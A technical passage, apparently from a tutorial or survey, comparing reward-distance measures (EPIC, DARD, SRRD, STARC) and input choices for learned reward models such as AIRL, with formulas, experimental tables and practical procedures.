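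This result doesn't contradict the regret bound, which guarantees only that a very small distance prevents a large loss. Two rewards can be far apart and still lead to the same behaviour. The transitions also came only from competent policies, the kind of coverage that missed Mirage. But the result means that a designer can't assume the closer of two imperfect rewards will train the better agent.

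### Rewards for impossible transitions

To compute m(s), EPIC pairs s with every state as a next state, including ones the agent could never reach in one step. A 10-by-10 grid with four actions has 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state. If moves are deterministic, only 400 of these can happen, so about 99% of the rewards in EPIC's averages belong to transitions that never occur.

A hand-written reward may give sensible numbers for these transitions. A neural network trained on real steps probably won't. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. They propose a distance called DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses a model of the dynamics to choose the next states:

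C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'')].

Here S' is a state the agent could reach from s with a random action, and S'' is one it could reach from s'. The shaping terms cancel as before, and the last step again computes the Pearson distance. Wulfe and colleagues consider only rewards that depend on (s,a,s') because, they note, equivalence under shaping isn't possible otherwise.

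The last term can still involve impossible transitions. Suppose an agent on a line moves one square left or right at each step, and the transition is from square 5 to square 6. S' can be 4 or 6 and S'' can be 5 or 7, so one of the four combinations is a jump from 4 to 7. This jump is still much closer to a real step than most of the pairs EPIC uses.

Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in Bouncing Balls, where an agent has to reach a goal without touching moving balls, and in Reacher, where a simulated arm has to reach a target. The table shows distances from the true reward, measured on transitions produced by random actions.

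| Environment and reward | DARD | EPIC | Return of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls: shaped reward, with noise on impossible transitions | 0.000 | 0.642 | 12.2 |
| Balls: learned from reward labels | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Balls: learned from preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher: shaped reward, with noise on impossible transitions | 0.000 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Reacher: learned from reward labels | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
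| Reacher: learned from preferences | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC gives the reward learned from labels a distance of 0.690, close to the 0.71 of an unrelated reward, although agents trained on the learned reward did well. When Wulfe and colleagues also trained the network on random pairs of states, its EPIC distance fell to 0.014, so the impossible transitions had caused the high distance. The test was a hard one for EPIC, because the researchers included the squared distance between s and s' in the network's inputs to provoke such errors.

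In Reacher, DARD ranks the two learned rewards correctly and EPIC does not. However, DARD's distances of 0.050 and 0.064 barely reflect the large gap between the two agents' scores, 82.3 and 32.8.

DARD also has a weakness that a state reward makes easy to see. Its canonical form is then

γ(R(s') − E[R(S')]),

the reward of the state entered, minus the average for the states the agent could have entered from s. If a robot takes very short steps and its reward changes smoothly, these differences are tiny, and small errors in a learned reward can drown them out. Wulfe and colleagues observed this problem in PointMaze, and recommend DARD only where neighbouring transitions have clearly different rewards.

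### When most transitions are missing

Often the user has only a batch of recorded transitions with their rewards and can't get the reward of any other. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that the shaping then no longer cancels in the usual estimate of EPIC. To average the rewards for transitions from s, the estimate adds up the available rewards but divides by the number it would have with full data, so each missing transition counts as a reward of zero.

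In one example with eight states, every transition has a reward of 1 plus random shaping, so the canonical reward should always be 0. It was 0 when all transitions were available, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.84 when a third of the transitions were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

Their own distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), adds four more averages:

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S₁) − R(s,A,S₂) − γR(S₃,A,S₄) + γ²R(S₁,A,S₅) − γR(S₂,A,S₆) + γR(S₃,A,S₆) − γ²R(S₄,A,S₅)].

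S₁ contains the states that follow s', and S₂ contains the non-terminal states that follow s. S₃ contains all starting states in the batch, and S₄ contains the states that follow them. S₅ contains the states that follow those in S₁, and S₆ contains the states that follow those in S₂. If R is shaped, each potential appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. Five of the seven averages use steps that follow the recorded dynamics. The last two mix states from different steps, but the batch always contains at least some of the transitions they need.

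Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on the shaping that remains when such mixed transitions are missing. If the largest potential is P and the largest reward is Z, the limits are P/Z for EPIC, 2P/(3Z) for DARD and P/(3Z) for SRRD. However, their measure divides the leftover shaping by the number of terms in each formula. SRRD's limit is half of DARD's only because SRRD has eight terms and DARD has four.

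The experiments are better evidence. On 20-by-20 versions of a grid world and Bouncing Balls, they compared separate batches from a reward and a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was 0. SRRD approached 0 with the fewest transitions, followed by DARD and then EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the batches covered less than 10% of all combinations however long the agent explored, and EPIC did hardly better than using no canonical form. SRRD also stayed ahead in tests that corrected the averages for missing data or filled the gaps by regression.

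They then identified which agent a reward came from by measuring its distance to labelled rewards. They tried seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of the 28 cases. The largest gain was for one kind of reward in a drone combat simulation, where accuracy was 78.3% with SRRD, 65.1% with DARD and 63.7% with EPIC. Most of the other gains were a few percentage points.

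### Removing S'-redistribution as well

EPIC, DARD and SRRD remove shaping and scaling, but their canonical forms don't remove S'-redistribution, which also leaves the policy ordering unchanged in a fixed environment. The STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) family of distances removes all three. To build one, Skalse and colleagues convert each reward to a canonical form that removes shaping and S'-redistribution, divide it by its size, and measure how far apart the results are.

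Their simplest canonical form uses the values V of any fixed policy, such as one that acts at random:

c(R)(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S') − V(s) + γV(S')],

where S' now follows the environment's dynamics. This is the advantage function, Q(s,a) − V(s), which also served to test equivalence in one environment.

The canonical form does not depend on s', even though s' appears on the left of the formula. It is a state-action reward, so a program whose reward function takes only a state and an action can store it. In each state, the advantages average to zero under the chosen policy, so with 100 states and 4 actions the canonical form has only 300 free values.

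STARC distances are zero exactly when two reward functions give the same ranking of policies in the given environment. They also bound the worst-case regret, which is the most return under R₁ that can be lost by switching to a policy whose return under R₂ is at least as high. This regret is divided by the difference between the best and worst returns under R₁. A distance is *sound* if the normalized regret is at most a constant times the distance, and *complete* if it is at least another constant times the distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances are both, and that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors. The constants depend on the environment, and the theorem doesn't give their values.

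### Why EPIC is not sound in this sense

EPIC fails the first test because its bound depends on the size of the reward, which can be large even when the agent has little influence over its return. Suppose every action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. The reward functions R₁ and R₂ both give 100 for arriving in B and −100 for arriving in A. R₁ also gives 1 for action a, while R₂ gives 1 for action b.

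The agent can't influence where it goes, so its actions only determine whether it gets the extra 1. The best policy for R₂ is the worst for R₁, so the regret is maximal. But in the canonical forms, the arrival rewards contribute ±100 and the actions only ±0.5, so the correlation is 0.99995 and the EPIC distance is 0.005. The advantages of the two actions are +0.5 and −0.5 under R₁ and the reverse under R₂, so a STARC distance is at its maximum.

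EPIC isn't complete either. It gives a positive distance to the earlier pair of rewards, which rank all policies alike in every environment but aren't shaping-equivalent. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC to show that fine-tuning brings the rewards of vision-language models closer to the true ones. Its description of EPIC as capturing only differences that affect optimal behaviour is too strong, because EPIC can also register differences that affect no behaviour.

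Skalse and colleagues criticise DARD too. The last term of its canonical form depends on s and s' together, so the canonical form isn't always a shaped version of the original reward. They also give an example in which three states follow one another in a fixed cycle, so the agent has no choices, but two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions have a positive DARD distance. This example assumes that the user draws s and s' independently. If the coverage distribution contains only possible transitions, as in the experiments by Wulfe and colleagues, the formula never uses an impossible transition in that cycle.

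### How the distances compare in tests

To compare these distances, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and computed distances for 49,152 pairs of rewards. They measured how well each distance correlated with the regret of optimal policies. They tried 223 variants, combining different canonical forms with different ways of measuring size and distance. The table shows the results for the usual root-sum-of-squares norm and for a version that weights each transition by its probability.

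| Canonical form | Correlation with regret, unweighted | Correlation with regret, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.615 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 |
| Shaping with policy values, without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.845 |
| STARC (advantages) | 0.856 | 0.856 |

STARC does best in both columns, but weighting transitions by their probability closes more than half of the gap between EPIC and STARC. So much of the reason EPIC does worse in this test is that it gives impossible transitions as much weight as likely ones. The best of all 223 variants, at 0.876, shaped the rewards with policy values but did not average over next states. The choice of norm can matter more than the canonical form, since one unfavourable combination reduced EPIC's correlation to 0.052.

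A second experiment, in Reacher, exposed the practical problem that a program has to estimate the values and the distance from samples because states and actions are continuous. On the scale Skalse and colleagues used, identical reward functions are 0 apart, unrelated ones about 1.41 and opposite ones 2.

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance | Correct distance |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly shaped copy | 0.897 | 0 |
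| Reward with a second, less important target | 1.257 | – |
| Random reward | 1.378 | about 1.41 |
| Opposite reward | 1.706 | 2 |

The estimates are in the right order, but the one for the shaped copy is about 0.9 when it should be 0. Skalse and colleagues suggest this one is too high because the calculation adds up absolute values, so all errors increase the result. That can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate for the opposite reward is too low. Errors in the estimated canonical forms probably weaken the correlation between them, which moves every estimate towards the value for an unrelated reward. The estimates are useful for ranking rewards but not for judging how close two rewards are.

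Nyanhongo and colleagues object that STARC needs a policy's values, which take repeated computation to estimate. They see this as somewhat self-defeating, since the point of comparing rewards directly is to avoid training agents. Estimating the values of one fixed policy is usually easier than finding the best policy, but it still takes more computation than averaging over a batch.

### Should the distance depend on the dynamics?

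In the two-state example, one action leads to A and the other to B. A designer who knows this can store R₂ as a state-action reward by giving each action the reward of the transition it causes. The table compares each version of R₂ with R₁, with STARC distances halved to match EPIC's scale.

| Compared with R₁ | EPIC, all combinations of s, a and s' | EPIC, possible transitions only | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
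| R₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R₂ stored by action | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| R₂ averaged into a state reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the right distance depends on whether the actions keep their destinations. If they do, the stored reward ranks policies exactly as R₁ does, so the distance should be 0. If the destinations are swapped, an agent trained on the stored reward settles in A and earns nothing there under R₁, so a distance of 0.85 is reasonable.

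Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to compare rewards when the dynamics may change. If a robot leaves the laboratory, for example, a distance that uses only the laboratory's dynamics can miss errors that matter elsewhere. Their example compares two rewards on a small grid, one of which has a "cliff" with a penalty of 4. When moves always succeed, both rewards have the same optimal policy. When the agent sometimes slips, only the cliff reward makes a detour worthwhile. EPIC gives the two rewards a distance of 0.27 without any information about slipping.

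Skalse and colleagues reply that STARC's dependence on the dynamics isn't a meaningful limitation. A program only needs to be able to sample from the dynamics, which reinforcement learning requires anyway, and doesn't need a formula for them. Someone interested in a different environment can use that environment's dynamics. They add that there are similar distances that don't use the dynamics, but these have weaker guarantees.

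The reply works when the user can sample from the environment where the agent will act. It doesn't help someone who publishes a reward for others to use, or who can't predict where an agent will act. As a compromise, a user who can list a few plausible environments can compute a STARC distance in each and report the largest.

### Choosing a distance

These methods need a reference reward to compare with. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends using distances to evaluate learned rewards without further training when a dataset includes the true rewards. When no true reward is available, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with each other, since a reward is more likely to be right if several methods arrive at a similar one.

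The choice then depends mainly on what the user knows about the environment and where the rewards are reliable.

| Situation | Distance | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The dynamics may change, and the rewards are reliable on every transition | EPIC | The distance changes greatly with the coverage distribution |
| The agent will act in one environment that the user can sample | STARC | A shaped copy of a reward is far from the original |
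| The rewards are learned, the dynamics are stable and a good model of them exists | DARD | Neighbouring transitions have nearly equal rewards |
| Only a batch of recorded transitions and rewards is available | SRRD | Two batches from the same reward are far apart |

Whichever distance the user chooses, the comparison can follow the same steps:

1. Leave both rewards in their original form. Don't average either one over next states to match the other's inputs, unless the averages use the dynamics of the environment in question.
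2. Make sure the comparison code passes the next state, even for rewards that ignore it.
3. Use the agent's own discount factor.
4. For STARC, compute the policy's values with the same dynamics as the averages. An appendix by Skalse and colleagues says that any environment will do, but with different dynamics, S'-redistribution changes the values and no longer cancels.
5. Measure three controls: the reference reward against a randomly shaped copy, a random reward and its own negative. On EPIC's scale the results should be about 0, 0.71 and 1. If the shaped copy comes out at 0.45, as it did in effect in Reacher, a learned reward at 0.5 may be nearly perfect.
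6. Repeat the measurement with transitions from random actions, from a competent policy and from a mixture. If the results disagree, look for the transitions on which the two rewards differ most.
7. Train agents on the few rewards that remain, and include the transitions they make in a final comparison. An agent that has found something like Mirage will then supply the transitions that the first measurement lacked.

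## Choosing the inputs of a learned reward model

The inputs chosen for a learned reward model before training determine which mistakes it can make. A model that takes the state, action and next state can represent the true reward and every shaped version of it, and these may all fit the data equally well. A model that takes only the state excludes nearly all shaping, but it can't represent a task that penalizes actions or in which particular moves between states matter.

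Shaping in a learned reward is often harmless, because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. It causes problems when people interpret individual rewards, change the discount factor or score short clips of behaviour. It also causes problems when a reward model that takes only the state and action has learned the shaping and the dynamics then change.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

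*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Many methods assume an expert who usually takes good actions and sometimes worse ones, with probability

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

Here Q and V are "soft" values, which include a bonus for acting unpredictably. The logarithm of the expert's probability of taking action a in state s is therefore the action's advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s).

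Fu and colleagues train two models against each other in their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). A classifier estimates the probability that a step came from the expert and not from the program's own policy π:

D(s,a,s') = exp f(s,a,s') / (exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s)).

The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a|s), so it learns to produce steps that look like the expert's. Once the policy matches the expert, the classifier's best output is 1/2 on every step. Then exp f = π(a|s), so f equals the expert's advantage.

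The advantage works as a reward in the training environment, but it mixes the reward with the values of later states there. Fu and colleagues therefore give shaping its own component:

f(s,a,s') = g + γh(s') − h(s).

The designer keeps g as the learned reward and can discard h, but this separates the two only if g has the right inputs. Suppose an agent can be in X or Y, and in both states action a leads to Y and action b leads to X. The true reward is 1 for each step that starts in Y, and γ is 0.9. The expert chooses action a 71% of the time in either state. Both of the following rewards fit this behaviour perfectly.

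| | a in X | b in X | a in Y | b in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(s), with h equal to the soft values | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| g(s,a), with h = 0 | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.34 | −1.24 |

If the two actions swap destinations, an agent trained on g(s) switches to b and still enters Y 71% of the time. An agent trained on g(s,a) keeps choosing a, so it enters Y only 29% of the time. The split into g and h doesn't prevent this, because g(s,a) can include whatever h leaves out.

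A model with inputs s and s' would still have worked after the swap. It would give −0.34 for entering Y and −1.24 for entering X, from either state. These numbers are the true reward shaped with the soft values as the potential, and they stay correct as long as the new environment has only moves that occurred in training.

This example also contradicts a theorem in the same paper, in which Fu and colleagues state that a reward must depend on the state alone to give the right policy under all dynamics. Adding a non-constant shaping term to any state-only reward produces a counterexample, because the new reward depends on the next state and still gives the right policy under all dynamics. Their proof uses a reward that depends on the action, so it rules out stored shaping but not shaping that uses the next state.

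### What a state-only g recovers

Kang sets out the conditions under which g(s) is the true reward apart from a constant:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- Each action in each state has one possible result.
- All states are linked, and each state can both follow and precede another step.
- Training reaches the exact optimum, where f equals the expert's advantage.

Under these conditions the advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), so

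g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

Let Δ = h − V. Rearranging gives r(s) − g(s) = γΔ(s') − Δ(s). The left side depends only on s, so Δ must have the same value at every state s' that can follow s. When these equalities link all states, Δ is a constant c, so h = V + c and g = r + (1 − γ)c.

Random dynamics break the argument in two places. First, the expert's advantage is one number for each state and action, while f also changes with the next state. If an action can lead to states with values of 10 and 0, then with γ = 0.9 the term γh(s') should differ by 9 between them, and no choice of g(s) can cancel that. Kang describes a later variant that removes this mismatch by replacing h(s') with its average under a learned model of the dynamics. Second, a non-constant potential can have the same average after every action, and the variant does not fix this.

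The restriction to state rewards also excludes many tasks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour, notes that economic applications rarely meet AIRL's assumptions, because utility usually depends on the action itself.

### The transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action in one particular state. The state-only version recovered this reward, and an agent trained on it was optimal after the transition probabilities changed. An agent trained on the state-action version's reward did only slightly better than random behaviour after the change. The method worked here even though its proof assumes deterministic transitions and these were random.

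They then tried two simulated robotics tasks. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze after a wall had moved. In the other, a four-legged "ant" had to run with two of its legs shrunk and disabled. Fu and colleagues report these average scores over five runs, where higher is better.

| Method | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, g(s) | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, g(s,a) | −31.2 | −41.4 |
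| Expert's policy copied by imitation, no reward learned | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Agent trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was nearly as good as the true one. With the ant, it was the only learned reward that produced forward movement, though it scored less than half as much as the true reward. Restricting the inputs to the state was not enough by itself, since an older method that classifies whole trajectories scored about −40 on both tasks with either set of inputs.

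The state-only version did worse when nothing changed between training and testing. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it scored 892, while the state-action version scored 1,840 and the expert 1,811. The usual reward for that task includes a penalty for large actions, which a reward that depends only on the state can't represent, although the experiment doesn't show that this caused the gap. The scores were closer on the undamaged ant, at 1,089 for the state-only version and 1,239 for the state-action version.

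These 2017 experiments used small networks and a linear g. Later work still favours state rewards for transfer. For instance, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them as usually more suitable. But newer results offer two ways to keep the action as an input.

### Demonstrations from several environments

Apart from rewards on steps the expert never takes, demonstrations under one set of dynamics determine a reward only up to shaping, and more demonstrations under the same dynamics don't remove this ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result from small tabular problems to general state and action spaces.

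A second environment can remove the ambiguity. In the example with X and Y, an expert who sees the destinations swap starts to prefer b, which rules out the g(s,a) in the table. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) studies how to choose the environments. After each demonstration, the paper's program estimates which environment would most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward, and the expert acts there next.

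They tested it with state-action rewards on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten training dynamics, and they measured its worst result on 1,000 new dynamics. The table shows how far that result fell short of the optimum, multiplied by 100. In the first column, the ten training dynamics differed from each other about equally, while in the second, some were near-duplicates and others were unusual.

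| How the method used the training dynamics | Equally different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most informative | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Took each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Used only one, and learned a reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Used only one, and copied the expert's actions | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With a single environment, learning a reward did worse than copying the expert's actions. The main gain came from using several environments, and choosing among them helped most when some differed more than others. In a second test with 100 mazes, the program did as well with 20 demonstrations in mazes it chose as with 100 in mazes taken in turn. It often chose mazes where the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the reachable squares had the same reward.

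Villin and colleagues also prove that some error can remain no matter how many demonstrations the program collects. If the new environment depends on a part of the reward that none of the training environments reveals, only a different set of training environments can help. Their experiments cover only small environments in which the program can solve each task exactly.

### Knowing the reward of one action

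A designer who has only one environment can instead fix the potential with outside knowledge. Economists often assume that they know the reward of one *anchor action* in every state. Kang's example is a study of bus maintenance in which the anchor action was replacing the engine, at a known cost.

Suppose an agent moves between A and B. In each state it can stay, which is known to earn 0, or go to the other state. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expert stays 40% of the time in A and 50% of the time in B. Staying leads back to the same state, so log π(stay|s) = γV(s) − V(s), which gives

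V(s) = −log π(stay|s) / (1 − γ).

The values are 9.16 for A and 6.93 for B. The reward for going from A to B is the log probability of that move, plus V(A), minus γV(B), or −0.51 + 9.16 − 6.24 = 2.41. The same calculation gives −2.01 for going from B to A. This method works for state-action rewards and random dynamics, and doesn't need linked states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends it to more general constraints, with a known action as a special case.

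Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because any behaviour can be fitted by some reward with a zero anchor. That is true in the training environment, but transfer requires the assumed anchor reward to be correct. If staying in B earns 1 instead of the assumed 0, the method returns a shaped version of the true reward, stored by state and action.

### What each kind of data reveals

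Designers can also learn rewards from people's comparisons between pieces of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues work out what each kind of data would leave undetermined about the reward, even with an unlimited amount of it. "Noisy" in the table means the expert or judge makes mistakes according to a known formula, with small mistakes more common than large ones.

| Data from one environment | What it leaves open about a transition reward |
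|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal where the expert goes |
| Noisy expert behaviour | Shaping with any potential, and S'-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with a potential that is equal in all starting states |
| Total rewards of whole trajectories | Shaping with a potential that is zero in all starting states |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Nothing |
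| Error-free comparisons of segments | The scale, and in some environments much more |

None of the kinds of data in the table determine the reward for transitions that can't happen. All except comparisons of segments also leave the reward undetermined for transitions the agent can't reach from a starting state.

Noisy comparisons provide more information about reward than error-free ones because the rate of mistakes depends on how much the two segments differ in return. In the model Skalse and colleagues use, a judge prefers the first of two segments with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)), where d is the first segment's return minus the second's and β measures the judge's accuracy. If β = 1 and the judge prefers a single step to an empty segment 73% of the time, the step's reward is about 1. An error-free judge would always prefer the step, which shows only that its reward is positive. Real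 judges may not follow this formula, in which case the exact reward values inferred from it can't be trusted.

People usually compare two clips of the same length and rarely compare a clip with an empty one. Comparisons between clips of equal length still reveal differences in potential between the states where clips from the same start can end. They can't reveal a constant added to every reward, because it changes both returns equally. Such a constant matters in a task that can end, so the designer of such a task needs some comparisons between clips of different lengths.

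Combining data sources helps only if they leave different ambiguities in the reward. Demonstrations from the same environment add nothing to unlimited noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, because they leave every ambiguity that the comparisons leave. Action values and total rewards complement each other, because action values determine the reward up to S'-redistribution, while total rewards determine it up to shaping. A reward change consistent with both would need a potential Φ with γE[Φ(S')] = Φ(s) for every state and action. With γ below 1, only a potential of zero satisfies this, so the two sources together determine the reward of every reachable transition.

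### How shaping changes comparisons between clips

By the telescoping sum, shaping adds γᵏΦ(s_k) − Φ(s₀) to the return of a clip of k steps. If two clips start in the same state, the second part cancels when someone compares them, but the first doesn't. The difference between their returns changes by

γᵏ · [Φ(end of first clip) − Φ(end of second clip)].

In this example, the docking robot earns 11 for docking, the doorway has a potential of 20, and the dock has a potential of 0. In one clip the robot docks on its first step and stays there, and in the other it waits in the doorway throughout.

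| Length of both clips | True return, docks | True return, waits | Shaped return, docks | Shaped return, waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 11 | 0 | −9 | −2 |
| 5 steps | 11 | 0 | −9 | −8.2 |
| 6 steps | 11 | 0 | −9 | −9.4 |
| 20 steps | 11 | 0 | −9 | −17.6 |

For clips of up to five steps, the shaped reward ranks waiting above docking. The optimal policy doesn't change, because the values of driving and waiting in the doorway both fall by 20. With γ = 1, the effect wouldn't shrink as clips get longer.

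A reward learned from demonstrations can therefore train a good agent and still rank short clips differently than people do, so testing it on such clips would underrate it. The same difference makes it possible to detect a potential from comparisons. With β = 0.1, a judge who follows the true reward prefers the one-step docking clip 75% of the time, while the shaped reward predicts 33%.

Judges may also introduce shaping. A judge who prefers a clip because it ends close to the goal is adding the value of the clip's last state to its return. For clips with the same start, this gives the same ranking as a reward shaped with that value as the potential. A reward model that takes the next state as an input can fit such judgements, but one that takes only the state and action can't if chance determines where the clip ends.

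### How one library handles the inputs

The Python package imitation provides AIRL and other reward-learning methods. Its standard reward network, `BasicRewardNet`, has a switch for each input. The state and action are on by default, and the next state and end-of-episode flag are off.

| Reward | Changes to the default settings |
|---|---|
| R(s,a) | None |
| R(s) | `use_action=False` |
| R(s') | `use_state=False`, `use_action=False`, `use_next_state=True` |
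| R(s,s') | `use_action=False`, `use_next_state=True` |
| R(s,a,s') | `use_next_state=True` |

A second class, `BasicShapedRewardNet`, adds a learned potential, as in AIRL. Its switches affect only g, because the potential always uses both states. The action is again on by default, so the defaults give g(s,a), the version that failed both of the 2017 robotics transfer tests. A state-only g requires `use_action=False`. The discount factor defaults to 0.99 and should match the agent's.

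After training, the attribute `.base` returns g without the shaping. The class documentation doesn't cover what happens to the potential when an episode ends. A user can check by subtracting the base output from the shaped output on a final step, with the end-of-episode flag set. The difference should be −Φ(s).

The imitation package's guide, *Reward Networks*, shows that a custom network receives all four inputs, so the designer, not the software, decides whether to leave one out. The package is no longer very active. Its Ecosyste.ms directory entry, *Imitation Learning Baseline Implementations*, lists 95 open issues and a last code change more than a year ago.

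### A procedure for choosing

1. **Decide how people will use the reward.** If its only use is to train an agent in the environment that supplied the data, shaping does no harm, and the model needs only enough inputs to express the task. If people will read the values or score clips with them, the potential has to be separate or fixed by outside knowledge.
2. **List what may change.** Different walls, a damaged leg or a new tool all change the dynamics. If any of these is likely, a state-action model trained in one environment is the riskiest choice. When the state contains the full history, as in text generation, this applies even to an arrival-state reward, which can hold any potential.
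3. **Check what the data can determine.** Demonstrations from one environment leave the potential open, so plan for several environments, a known action or a state-only g. For comparisons, include clips that start alike and end differently, and clips of different lengths.
4. **Choose the narrowest signature that can express the task.** Fit a wider one as well and compare them on data not used in training. If the narrow model is clearly worse, the task probably depends on the input it lacks.
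5. **Test the result after a change.** Alter the dynamics in simulation, train a new agent on the learned reward and see what it does. Where the true reward is available, measure the distance to it too.

| Situation | Inputs | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The environment stays the same | R(s,a), or R(s,a,s') if outcomes matter | The trained agent does worse than the expert |
| The dynamics change and only states matter | g(s) with a separate potential | g(s,a) fits new demonstrations much better |
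| The dynamics change, actions matter and several environments are available | R(s,a), fitted to all of them | Predictions fail in an environment left out of training |
| The dynamics change, actions matter and only one environment is available | R(s,a) with one known reward per state | Small changes to the known rewards alter the best policy in the new environment |
| People judge clips partly by where they end | R(s,a,s') with a separate potential | The model predicts judgements well for clips of one length but not another |
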